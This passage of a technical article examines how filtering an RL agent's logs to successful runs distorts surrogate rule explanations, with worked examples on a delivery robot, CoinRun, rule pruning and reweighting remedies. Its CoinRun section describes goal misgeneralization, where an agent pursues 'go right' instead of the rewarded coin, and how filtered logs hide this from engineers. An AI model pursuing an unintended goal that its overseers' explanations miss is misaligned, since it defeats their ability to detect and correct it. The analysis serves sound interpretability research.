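Eysenbach and colleagues found that similar algebra applies to agents that pursue several tasks. Such an agent's actions depend on its current task, but the training method pools experience from all tasks. Where the agent visits the same state in two tasks, the method in effect averages the two policies and then reweights the average by Q. In a toy problem with two tasks, the resulting policies had returns about 13% lower than the originals. A feature map causes the same kind of averaging when it leaves out the agent's goal, as the one in McCarthy and colleagues' gridworld often does.

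If McCarthy and colleagues had kept only the gridworld runs that reached the goal, the lava rule's agreement with the agent would have risen from 99% to 100%, and the data would have contained none of the agent's fatal steps into lava.

### When success means passing a return threshold

If a trajectory counts as a success when its return (total reward) reaches a threshold, its chance of being kept depends on both the state s it has reached and the reward it collected before s. For example, if the threshold is 50 points, a run that reaches s with 40 points is more likely to pass than one that reaches s with 5, even though the agent acts the same way from s in both.

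The usual solution is to add the reward so far to the state. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the next pair of state and reward so far depends only on the current pair and the action. *R2L* (2025) uses an equivalent pair, the state and the return still needed to pass the threshold. V is then the chance of passing the threshold from a given state and reward so far, Q is the same chance after a given action, and both formulas hold again.

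But including the score can make the filter's effect look like a strategy. Suppose an agent reaches its last decision with 6 points half of the time and 2 points the other half. It ignores its score and is equally likely to choose a safe move that earns 2 points or a gamble that has equal chances of earning 6 points or nothing. An engineer keeps the trajectories that end with at least 8 points.

| Points before the move | Move | Share of all runs | Chance of reaching 8 | Share of retained runs |
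|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Safe | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | Gamble | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | Safe | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Gamble | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |

If the features leave out the score, each move accounts for half of the retained data, which happens to be the correct proportion. If the features include the score, the agent seems to play safe two times out of three when it has 6 points and to gamble every time when it has 2. A rule learner could easily output the rule that the agent takes risks when it is behind, which would be a sensible strategy but isn't the one this agent follows.

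When an engineer keeps the above-average runs or the top k per cent, the threshold depends on the other runs. With thousands of runs, the threshold is close to a fixed value, so the formulas apply with that value. For the top k per cent, Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the corresponding quantile of the agent's return distribution.

Weighting trajectories leads to a similar formula. If each trajectory has weight w, the frequency of action a in state s becomes π(a|s) times the average weight of the trajectories that take a in s, divided by the average weight of all trajectories that pass through s. A filter is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0. Researchers have long used such weights in training. For example, *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method in which actions from runs with higher returns count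 for more when the next policy is fitted. The average weights must account for the whole trajectory. Brun and Sun define Q and V for general rewards as expected future reward, and point out that π(a|s) × Q(s,a)/V(s) is then no longer the distribution of actions given success.

Very high thresholds can favour unreliable actions. Russo illustrates this with an agent that chooses equally often among 100 actions. One gives an average reward of 0.9, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. A volatile action from the middle of Russo's range, with rewards following a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, passes a threshold of 0.9 in about 20% of attempts, compared with 58% for the reliable action. At a threshold of 0.99, the volatile action passes in 6.4% of attempts and the reliable one in only 1.5%, so the agent appears to avoid the best action in the filtered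 data.

### Selection on luck

The filter also changes how the environment appears to respond. After action a in state s, the environment moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and from there the agent succeeds with probability V(s′). Assuming again that the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives:

P(s′ | s, a, success) = P(s′|s,a) × V(s′) / Q(s,a)

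Suppose that when the robot takes the detour on a wet floor, it slips 80% of the time, never delivers after a slip, and always delivers if it stays upright. Then V is 0 after a slip and 1 otherwise, and Q(wet, detour) is 0.2. In the retained data, the probability of staying upright is 0.2 × 1/0.2 = 1, so all 20 remaining wet-floor trajectories show a safe detour. The rule "IF the floor is wet THEN take the detour" is still correct, but anyone who judged the detour's safety from these runs would overestimate it.

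Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the problem with a gambling task. An agent chooses each of three actions equally often. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. If we keep only the runs with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds of them contain the sure action and one-third contain one of the gambles. That gamble never loses in these runs, although it loses 2.5 on average. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could have produced this set of runs in the real environment, because the losing gambles are missing.

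They then tested Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict the action from the state and the desired return. It averaged −0.02 on this task, although always taking the sure action would have earned 1. They traced the failure to conditioning on each run's own return. Their alternative, which groups runs in a way that doesn't depend on randomness in the environment and conditions on each group's average return, earned 1.

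Luck also explains why imitating the successful runs would not reproduce them. Russo warns against confusing the states in an agent's successful runs with the states a new agent would visit if it copied the actions in those runs. For example, the delivery robot is deterministic and its labels are correct, so a perfect copy would behave exactly like the original. The copy would find a wet floor in 10% of its runs, compared with 2.2% in the retained data.

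Russo's claim that the two sets of states match in a deterministic environment holds if every run starts in the same state. If starting states vary, the filter favours lucky starts, just as it favours lucky transitions. Chance determines at the start whether the floor is wet, and how many valuable rocks the map has in the planning experiments of Veronese and colleagues.

We can combine all of these effects by following one successful trajectory from start to end. The filter multiplies the probability of its starting state by V(s₀)/P(success), of each action by Q(s,a)/V(s), and of each transition by V(s′)/Q(s,a). Almost everything cancels:

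V(s₀)/P(success) × Q(s₀,a₀)/V(s₀) × V(s₁)/Q(s₀,a₀) × … = 1/P(success)

For a successful delivery on a wet floor, the three factors are 0.222 for the start, 1 for the action and 5 for not slipping. Their product is 1.11, the same as for a success on a dry floor. A filter on binary success therefore treats skilful and lucky successes alike. If the agent is deterministic, every action factor is 1, and only luck, at the start or along the way, separates its successful runs from its failed ones.

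## Which rules an explainer can still recover

A surrogate fitted to an agent's successful runs can miss one of the agent's true rules for three reasons. A different rule may fit every retained (state, action) pair equally well. The data may contain too few examples of the states where the rule applies. Or there may be enough examples, but the learning algorithm drops the rule because it covers such a small part of the data.

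### Two rules that fit the same runs

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In these levels, "go right" and "go to the coin" always lead in the same direction, so you can't tell from a log of them, however long, which rule the agent follows. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

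In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a simple script that kept moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the agent passed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it. Two of the five authors work for a company whose method the paper promotes, but the result for the ordinary agent agrees with the earlier experiment.

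A success filter would keep about 29,600 of those 50,000 runs. "Go right" and "go to the coin" give different directions only when the coin is to the agent's left, which happens only after the agent has passed it. An agent that never turns back can't collect a coin it has passed, so every record in which the two rules differ comes from a failed run, and the filter removes them all. With the unfiltered log, an explainer could easily have identified which rule the agent followed, because a run can last 1,000 steps and an agent stuck at the wall could add hundreds of records with the coin on its left.

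The filter kept the levels where the coin happened to lie on the agent's path. In the retained runs, the coin is in a different place each time and the agent always reaches it, so viewers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent's rule is "go to the coin".

Because the data don't distinguish between the rules, the one the surrogate learns depends on its features and on the learner's bias. "Go right" needs no conditions, so a learner biased toward short rules would choose it and be correct about this agent. But if an agent had trained with coins in random places and learned to seek them, a log from levels with the coin at the far right would produce the same short rule, which would be wrong about that agent.

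Even "go right" was uncertain at first, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so an engineer relying on those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

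A success filter hides the difference between two rules only if the agent tends to fail, or score less, where the rules disagree. In another of their games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up a key each time. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which fits "collect keys" better than "open chests". Collecting the extra keys takes time but loses no reward, so a filter on undiscounted return would keep these runs and the engineer could see the pointless collecting. A filter on discounted return would tend to discard them because the rewards come later.

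Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training in which only a few levels separate the intended goal from an unintended one. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that follows the unintended goal, though they don't prove that this is likely. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and therefore at most α on average.

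If two surrogate rules disagree on 2% of the records and the true one matches every record, the false one still has a fidelity of 98%. An engineer who accepts any surrogate within two percentage points of the best could accept the false rule.

A small share of evidence that distinguishes between possible rules can be enough if the learner uses it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the trained agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent collected them anywhere in a level.

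### Too few successful visits

Suppose an agent enters a certain region, meaning a group of similar states, in 0.5% of its trajectories. It succeeds in 10% of those and in 90% of all trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the region appears in 0.005 × 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.056% of successful trajectories, or one in 1,800.

| | Unfiltered | Successful only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits in 1,000 trajectories | 5 | 0.56 |
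| Chance of no visits in 1,000 trajectories | 0.7% | 57% |
| Chance of at least five visits in 1,000 trajectories | 56% | 0.03% |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one recorded visit | 598 | 5,990 |

If the dataset has no states from the region, the surrogate can include a rule for it only by luck. Running the agent more often can fix this unless V, the chance of success from the region, is zero. The filter multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1/V, which is ten here.

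The chance of five visits matters because engineers can require a minimum number of records in each leaf of a decision tree. If each visit adds one record and the minimum is five, the rule for this region has about an even chance of appearing in a tree fitted to 1,000 unfiltered trajectories and almost no chance in a tree fitted to 1,000 successful ones. If a visit lasts twenty steps, a single successful trajectory through the region can meet the minimum. But all twenty records come from one run, possibly a lucky one, so the number of records in the leaf overstates the evidence for the rule.

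Rules based on a few examples are often wrong. In a set of rules joined by OR, each rule is a disjunct, and a small disjunct covers only a few training examples. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to the high error rates of small disjuncts, which later researchers confirmed on many datasets. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of this research, describes a decision tree for a dataset of voting records. Its smallest disjuncts accounted for 20% of the correctly classified test examples but more than 90% of the errors. If such a tree made 50 errors in 1,000 tests, these small disjuncts would be wrong at least 19% of the time and the rest less than 1% of the time.

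One reason is that a few examples can't determine exactly when a rule applies. In 100 runs of the delivery robot, we would expect only two wet-floor records to pass the filter. Suppose the log also contains ten yes/no features unrelated to the robot's choice, such as whether it is evening, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. About five of them will have the same value in both records by chance. If both deliveries were in the evening, the data would also fit a rule that the robot takes the detour only when the floor is wet and it is evening. With 20 wet-floor records, the chance that any of the ten features has the same value in every record is about 1 in 50,000.

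An engineer can't just delete the small disjuncts, because they often correspond to real but rare situations. Holte and colleagues also found that a learner can't eliminate all of them and still predict accurately. A success filter creates more of these doubtful rules in situations where the agent often fails.

### When the learner drops the rule

Many learning algorithms remove small rules deliberately, to keep the result readable and to avoid fitting noise. Cost-complexity pruning, a standard method for decision trees, gives each tree a cost and chooses the tree with the lowest:

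cost = share of records misclassified + penalty × number of leaves

Suppose the penalty is 0.05. For the delivery robot, a tree that tests whether the floor is wet has two leaves and makes no mistakes. A tree that always predicts the short route has one leaf and misclassifies every wet-floor record.

| Data | Wet-floor records | Cost with the wet-floor split | Cost without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
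| All runs | 10% | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | The split stays |
| Successful runs | 2.2% | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.022 + 0.05 = 0.072 | Pruning removes it |

The penalty for the extra leaf is 0.05, so the explainer keeps the split only if wet floors make up more than 5% of the data. After filtering, they fall short of this because only 20% of the robot's wet-floor runs succeeded. If more than about 46% had succeeded, the explainer would keep the split.

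A penalty of 0.05 is heavy, but an engineer who wants a very small tree might choose it. Some programs use Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the actions in a leaf are, instead of the share of errors. The result here is the same, because the split reduces impurity by 0.18 in the full log but by only 0.043 in the retained data.

RIPPER, the rule learner that Tappler and colleagues used in LEGIBLE, would probably keep the wet-floor rule in both cases. It grows each rule by adding conditions on part of the data, then deletes conditions if this improves the rule on the rest, usually a third of the records. About seven of the 20 retained detours would fall in that third. "IF the floor is wet THEN take the detour" fits all of them without exceptions, so pruning can't improve it. With two retained detours, a random third of the data would contain neither of them 44% of the time, and the pruning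 step would then have no examples in favour of the rule.

LEGIBLE makes rare rules harder to learn in two other ways. Tappler and colleagues changed the growing step to favour features that were important to the agent's decisions. They measured importance with LIME, which estimates which features influenced a single decision, and added up the results over a sample of logged records. A feature that affects the agent only in rare states therefore gets a low total. LEGIBLE also requires a rule to apply to at least 1% of the records, which would remove more rules if an engineer had first filtered the runs by return. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time overall but 15% of the time in some region, a rule for that region that applies to 5% of the unfiltered records would apply to only about 0.8% of the retained ones.

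With the logic learner ILASP, the importance of rare examples depends on their penalties. ILASP scores a set of rules by adding its length to the penalties of all the examples it fails to cover, and chooses the set with the lowest score (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*). The rules must cover any example with an infinite penalty. According to *A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022), the penalty is infinite by default when the user gives an example no weight.

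For the robot, suppose each retained run gives one example, each uncovered example adds a penalty of 1, and length counts actions and conditions. The two true rules have one action and one condition each, so their total length is 4. The single rule "take the short route" has no conditions, so its length is 1, but it leaves every wet-floor example uncovered. The true rules therefore have the lower total of length and penalties only if there are at least four wet-floor examples. In 100 runs, the chance of this is 99% without the filter and 14% with it.

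*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) describes a similar effect in an earlier version of ILASP, which may have to collect many examples of one kind before leaving them uncovered worsens the score more than adding a rule would. ILASP allows uncovered examples because some may be mislabelled, according to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020). The labels in a deterministic agent's log are all correct, but the score treats a correct example of a rare situation the same as a mislabelled one.

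Infinite penalties for uncovered examples would preserve the wet-floor rule even if only one example passed the filter. But rules that infer actions from features can't cover both of two examples with the same features and different actions. In their paper on macro-actions, Veronese and colleagues formally require the rules to cover every example, but their published rules leave some uncovered. At least some of the penalties must therefore have been finite, although the paper doesn't give their values.

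It also doesn't report how many examples support each rule, which makes one result hard to interpret. In rocksample, the rules for starting to move north, south or east require a rock in that direction with at least a 60% or 70% probability of being valuable. The westward rules apply only to a rock in the next cell whose probability of being valuable is below 90%. This difference may reflect a real habit, such as approaching doubtful rocks to check them, or it may come from a small number of westward moves, since the agent is rewarded for leaving the grid on the right. The westward rules have the highest coverage of the four directions, at 99%, but high coverage is easier to achieve with few examples.

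### What the surrogate predicts instead

A surrogate that has lost a rule usually still makes a prediction for the states where the rule applied. After pruning, the robot's decision tree predicts the short route on every floor. This matches 97.8% of the retained records, so the tree looks reliable, but it is wrong whenever the floor is wet.

Rule lists often end with a default action, which they predict when no rule applies. It is usually the most common action in the data. In the gridworld of McCarthy and colleagues, the first set of rules lists only conditions for turning, so they predict "forward" for any view that matches none of them, including views the agent never saw.

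After a success filter, the most common action in the dataset is the agent's most common action in successful runs, which contain fewer difficult states. The surrogate therefore tends to predict that the agent acts as it normally does in the states that the filter removed. This can make the agent look better or worse than it is. The robot looks reckless because the surrogate predicts that it takes the short route on wet floors. An agent that stops abruptly in an emergency might appear to keep driving sensibly.

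A logic program like those of Veronese and colleagues has no automatic default, so when no rule applies it produces no action and the engineer can see the gap. But ILASP's preference for short rules can remove conditions, as when it reduces the robot's policy to "take the short route". A rule without conditions applies in every state, including those with no examples. Such a rule would also get a perfect activation rate, the score that Veronese and colleagues propose for rules extracted from trained agents. The score measures how often the rules produce an action among the steps where the agent took it, so it doesn't count the states where the rule applies but the agent did something else.

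LEGIBLE's rules are deliberately incomplete. When Tappler and colleagues use them to guide an agent, the agent's own network chooses the action whenever no rule prescribes one, so the engineer can leave a state without a rule instead of guessing one.

### Which remedies work

More data, a larger surrogate and a different rule language can each help with some kinds of loss but not others. The second column below assumes that the engineer still discards failures.

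| Reason for the loss | More runs | A larger surrogate | A different rule language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retained record separates two rules | No | No | No, although it may change which rule the learner prefers |
| Too few examples | Yes, if the agent sometimes succeeds there | No | Sometimes, by pooling similar states |
| The learner drops the rule | Only if it counts records rather than shares | Yes | Sometimes, if the rule becomes shorter |

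Filtering another million CoinRun levels in the same way would add more runs in which "go right" and "go to the coin" agree. A larger surrogate could fit these runs in more ways, but the runs still wouldn't distinguish between the two rules. Adding the coin's position to the features would let the surrogate express "go to the coin", but it wouldn't provide evidence for or against that rule.

When a learner drops a rule, whether more data would help depends on how the learner scores errors. In cost-complexity pruning with a fixed penalty, only the share of wet-floor records matters, and it stays near 2.2% however many runs the engineer collects. ILASP adds up the penalties of individual examples, so with 1,000 runs it would almost certainly keep a rule that it would probably drop with 100.

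The most direct way to keep a rule that has enough examples is to allow a larger surrogate. Any leaf penalty below 0.022 keeps the robot's wet-floor split, and an engineer who tested penalties on held-out records would probably choose a value that low. In ILASP, a penalty of 4 per example would keep the rule even with a single wet-floor record. But a random exploratory move could then also produce a rule, and the engineer would have to separate the real exceptions from the accidental ones.

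A rule language with variables can make better use of scarce examples. In pocman, Veronese and colleagues wrote every move as one action with a variable for the direction, so examples from all four directions supported the same rule. In rocksample, they treated each direction as a separate action and learned separate rules. Suppose four regions differ only in direction and each is as rare as the one in the table of visits. Pooling them would reduce the chance of finding no example in 1,000 successful trajectories from 57% to about 11%.

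Pooling works only if the agent behaves the same way in all four directions. Tappler and colleagues took rules learned from Pac-Man agents, rotated them to cover every direction, and forced the agents to follow them. Depending on the level, between 8% and 16% of these rotated rule sets significantly increased the agent's reward. The agents can't have been following those rules in every direction, because enforcing them would then have changed nothing. In two levels, one such rule was not to go north when there is a wall and no food to the north. This rule makes sense in any direction, but a surrogate that applied it to all four would have described a better player than the agent.

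## Describing the agent or extracting a good policy

An engineer could give three reasons for discarding failed runs: the failures may have been bad luck, a short explanation should concentrate on important behaviour, and the rules may be meant for reuse in another system. Reuse is a good reason, but the rules then describe a good policy rather than the trained agent.

### Failures as bad luck

An agent can act well and still fail because the environment responds badly. If most failures happen this way, discarding the failed runs looks like removing noise.

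But the noise is in the outcomes, while an explainer fits rules to states and actions. If a robot takes the detour and then slips, the record of its states and actions is as accurate as one from a run that ended in a delivery.

The argument doesn't work even if every failure is bad luck. If each run has the same chance of failing, whatever states it passes through, the filter removes a random sample of the log and leaves the surrogate with fewer examples of the same behaviour. If bad luck is more common in some states, such as on wet floors, the filter mostly removes records of those states. In either case, the remaining records are no more accurate, and they still include the lucky successes.

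A better version of the argument is about faults that corrupt the records. A broken sensor might log the wrong state and also make the agent fail. The engineer should then remove every step recorded while the sensor was broken, including those in successful runs, because a low return is only a rough sign of the fault.

### Spending a few rules on what matters

A summary of ten rules can't cover everything, so it seems right to cover the decisions that matter most. How often a state appears in successful runs doesn't measure how much the decision there matters. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks states by how much the agent's decisions there matter for earning reward, and includes visit frequency only as a naive baseline.

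Suppose an agent faces a routine decision in 95% of runs and an emergency in the other 5%, and always takes the better of two actions. In the routine case, the better action succeeds 99% of the time and the worse one 98%. In the emergency, the better action succeeds 30% of the time and the worse one never does. A surrogate that gets the routine decision wrong would lower the success rate by 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points. Getting the emergency wrong would lower it by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 points. The emergency rule has the larger effect on success, but keeping only successful runs reduces the emergency's share of the data from 5% to 1.6%, which makes a learner more likely to drop the rule.

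A low V(s) shows only that the agent usually fails from s with the actions it takes. If every action fails there, the decision doesn't matter and removing the state is justified. But another action might have worked, and an engineer looking for faults would particularly want to find that state.

A short summary can leave out important states even without a filter. The gridworld in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* has 20 by 20 cells, with some mud near the centre. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a muddy cell. The trained agent walks around the mud, but the two-rule summary (go to the right border, then up) would lead straight through it from some starting cells. Restoring the detour took five more rules. It is better to choose what goes into a short summary by weighting states by how much the choice of action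 matters there, as the tree-extraction method VIPER does.

### When the rules are meant for reuse

The filter's distortion is useful if the engineer wants rules that perform well rather than rules that match the original agent. The agent in the earlier example takes action a 60% of the time, with a 40% success rate, and action b 40% of the time, with a 90% success rate, so it succeeds in 60% of its attempts. In its successful runs, it takes b 60% of the time. A policy that copied the frequencies in those runs would succeed in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 70% of its attempts.

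Zhong and colleagues write the change in an action's frequency as π(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / V(s). For a single decision, the success rate therefore rises by the variance of Q over the agent's choices, divided by V. This increase is 0.06/0.60 = 0.10 here, and it can never be negative. But the same shift makes the copied policy a worse description of the agent, because the copied policy prefers b and the agent prefers a.

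Russo lists several fields that use this method, including language modelling, where researchers fine-tune models on their own reasoning that led to a correct answer, and robotics, where they use success detectors to select data. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions, and filtered behaviour cloning copies only the better runs.

*Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced the return-conditioned network that Paster and colleagues later tested, used filtered cloning as a baseline. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, pass through a second and reach a door in a third. The data came from an agent that moved at random and succeeded about 3.1% of the time. A network trained to copy all 1,000 random runs succeeded in 1.4% of its attempts, while one trained to copy only the successful runs, perhaps 31 of them, succeeded in 69.9%. Rules fitted to the successful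 runs might well include "pick up the key, then go to the door", which is good advice for the task but would be a false description of the agent that produced the runs, since it moved at random.

The paper also compared copying all the data with copying only the 10% from the runs with the highest returns, in four simulated control tasks where an expert scores 100.

| Task | One agent: all data | One agent: top 10% | Training history: all data | Training history: top 10% |
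|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 42.9 | 4.3 | 40.8 |
| Hopper | 63.9 | 65.9 | 27.6 | 70.6 |
| Walker | 77.3 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Reacher | 58.4 | 51.0 | 5.4 | 33.1 |

Filtering helped a lot when the data came from an agent's whole training history, presumably because it selected the later, better versions. When the data came from a single fixed policy, filtering made little difference in three tasks and made results worse in the fourth. Someone explaining an agent usually has the log of one trained agent, so even an engineer who cares only about performance may gain little from filtering. The random agent with the key gained so much from it because that agent's choices varied widely in quality.

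Filtering also leaves less data to learn from. On a small sample of Atari games, copying only the top 10% of the data instead of all of it lowered the Pong score from 85.2 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The best percentage varied between tasks, and according to the paper, the only way to find it is to run the resulting policies in the environment.

Later work strengthened the case for filtering. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) took 1,500 runs of a robot arm trying to lift a cube and trained a small network on only the 244 that succeeded. Its best success rate was 94%, compared with 46% for a network that copied every run. These runs, too, came from several stages of training. In locomotion tasks where the reward arrived only at the end, filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on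 seven of nine datasets.

### Limits on extracting a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when conditioning on a high return gives a nearly optimal policy. Suppose a run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε, and the data-collecting agent reaches the target return with probability at least α from any start. With a well-chosen target, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible return by at most:

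ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

The bound is zero in a deterministic environment if some runs reach the target. It grows quickly when good runs are rare or the environment is unpredictable.

Their analysis of copying the top fraction of runs similarly assumes that, from every state, the agent has at least some minimum chance of finishing in that fraction. Difficult states are the most likely to violate this assumption, so the filter can extract a good policy for ordinary situations but provide almost no guidance for difficult ones. Eysenbach and colleagues show that when an agent pursues several tasks, imitating past successes doesn't necessarily improve the policy.

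Researchers who want reusable behaviour have therefore started to keep some failures. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues review studies, available up to August 2026, of ways to transfer skills from one language-model agent, the teacher, to another, the student. They note that keeping only clean successes can remove examples of diagnosis and recovery. In one of their examples, the teacher searches successfully and then summarises the document it found. A student that leaves out a required argument gets an error message instead, and the successful runs may never show what to do next. They suggest keeping a failed decision together with its correction.

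Luo and colleagues also stress that a student trained on a teacher's recorded runs learns only from situations the teacher encountered. However many successful runs the student has copied, one early mistake can take it into a situation it never saw in training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) proposes weighting each failed run instead of rejecting it outright. Favouring successes therefore makes sense when the aim is reuse, but discarding every failure can be a mistake.

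### Rules that help a planner

Veronese and colleagues learned rules from POMCP runs with above-average returns in order to guide planners, so the rules should be judged by whether they improve the planners' performance. POMCP favours the suggested moves in its simulations but gives every other move some probability, so with enough simulations it can overcome a bad rule. A second planner, DESPOT, uses the suggested moves to estimate a minimum return and skips options that look unpromising.

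In rocksample, the rules were learned on maps with four rocks and tested with eight rocks on grids of increasing size. POMCP's returns were much higher with the learned rules than without them, and almost as high as with hand-written rules. DESPOT's returns were similar with the learned and the hand-written rules when both used a crude minimum estimate, but they were highest with a hand-written estimate and a better upper bound.

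The pocman results were more mixed. The table gives DESPOT's average discounted return with an upper bound that treats the hidden state as known. In the last column, a default of moving north replaces the rules.

| Test setting | Learned rules | Hand-written rules | Move north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small map, 2 ghosts (as in training) | 59.0 | 52.4 | 35.6 |
| Large map, 4 ghosts | 71.5 | 72.6 | 21.8 |
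| Small map, 2 ghosts, more aggressive, less food | 21.2 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Large map, 4 ghosts, more aggressive, less food | 12.9 | 16.3 | −1.4 |

The learned rules always beat the default and did best on the small map. With a cruder upper bound, they still beat the default in all four settings, but the hand-written rules beat them in three. In POMCP, even the hand-written rules hardly improved the return on the large map.

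These results support reusing the rules, but they don't show that filtering helped, because there were no unfiltered rules for comparison. They also don't show how the original planner behaves. The tests measure the return of a planner that receives suggestions, and it can get a higher return by following a suggestion that POMCP on its own would rarely have chosen.

### Mario rules that fit but play badly

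A surrogate can also match recorded behaviour and still perform badly. The researchers behind the muddy gridworld trained an agent to collect red coins and avoid green and blue ones in a level of a Mario game. They recorded 50 complete runs without selecting by return. In each state, they accepted as correct every action whose probability was at least 90% of the most likely action's, so the learner could choose whichever action made the rules simpler.

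Mario has to move right to finish the level, but seven of the ten resulting rules are to jump. One of the others is to move right when there is a brick in one position and a red coin in another. The researchers regard the list as a high-level description of the agent, but concede that it overemphasises jumping and that a program following it earns low returns.

The sets of accepted actions may be part of the reason. Suppose that in some state the agent jumps with probability 0.50 and moves right with probability 0.47. Both actions are in the set, so a rule that always outputs "jump" counts as correct every time, even though the agent moves right in nearly half of its visits to that state.

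To fix the rules, the researchers ran the agent again and compared its action with the rules' prediction at each step. Where the two differed, they added the state and the agent's action to the training data for the rule responsible. They balanced these with examples that the rule had predicted correctly, then retrained. Over 50 runs, the refined rules performed about as well as the agent. Because the corrections were the agent's own actions, they probably also made the rules more faithful to the agent. Copying only successful runs can instead make the rules less faithful.

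### Three questions a set of rules can answer

The agent that chooses between a and b gives a different answer to each of these questions:

| Question | Answer | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do? | It takes a 60% of the time | Unfiltered runs or query access |
| What does it do when it succeeds? | It took b in 60% of its successes | Successful runs and a stated definition of success |
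| What works in the task? | Always taking b, which succeeds 90% of the time | Trials of each action, or of the finished rules |

Only rules that describe what the agent actually does support predictions of its behaviour, including its mistakes. An engineer needs these rules to find faults or decide whether to deploy the agent. They may describe bad decisions, and a readable model that replaced those decisions with good ones would be a worse explanation.

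Rules about what the agent does when it succeeds describe past runs. They can suggest which actions helped, especially when compared with failed runs. They generally can't predict the agent's next action, because nobody knows during a run whether it will succeed. They can do so only if the agent is deterministic, the state description is complete, and the dataset still has records of the current state from successful runs.

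Rules about what works can be used to advise a planner or another agent. They need to be tested in the environment, because an action can be common in successful runs by luck. They don't have to match the original agent's behavior, and the best rules may contradict it.

The tests with DESPOT give some evidence that the pocman rules work, even though they permit moves towards a likely ghost. Veronese and colleagues would have to check the rules against all of POMCP's runs to claim that POMCP itself takes such risks.

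## Recovering the states that successful runs leave out

An engineer who still has the failed runs can put them back into the dataset. If those runs are gone but the trained agent is still available, the engineer can query it to get its actions in states that no retained run contains.

### Working from logs alone

The simplest remedy is to keep every trajectory and label it as a success or a failure. The engineer fits the surrogate to all the pairs and uses the labels to give each rule a success rate. One of the delivery robot's rules would then read "IF the floor is wet THEN take the detour (100 records, 20% delivered)", which shows what the agent does and where it often fails.

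The outcome label shouldn't be one of the surrogate's input features. The agent that takes action a 60% of the time and action b 40% of the time took b in 60% of its successes and a in 90% of its failures (0.36/0.40). A decision tree with the outcome as a feature would learn "IF the run succeeds THEN b, otherwise a", which nobody can apply during a run because the outcome isn't known yet. Averaging over successes and failures in their true proportions recovers the agent's real preference for a: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

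If the complete log is too large, the engineer can drop trajectories at random, or keep every failure and one success in ten and count each kept success ten times.

When the failures are gone, the engineer can try to undo the filter by giving each retained pair the weight 1/Q(s,a). The filter multiplied the frequency of each pair by Q(s,a)/P(success), so the weight cancels the part that differs between pairs:

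d(s) × π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / P(success) × 1/Q(s,a) = d(s) × π(a|s) / P(success)

P(success) is the same for every pair and disappears when we rescale the weights to add up to 1. This leaves d(s) × π(a|s), the distribution in the unfiltered log, wherever Q is above zero. For the robot's 1,000 runs:

| Pair | Number retained | Q | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, short route | 882 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 900 |
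| Wet floor, detour | 20 | 0.20 | 5 | 100 |

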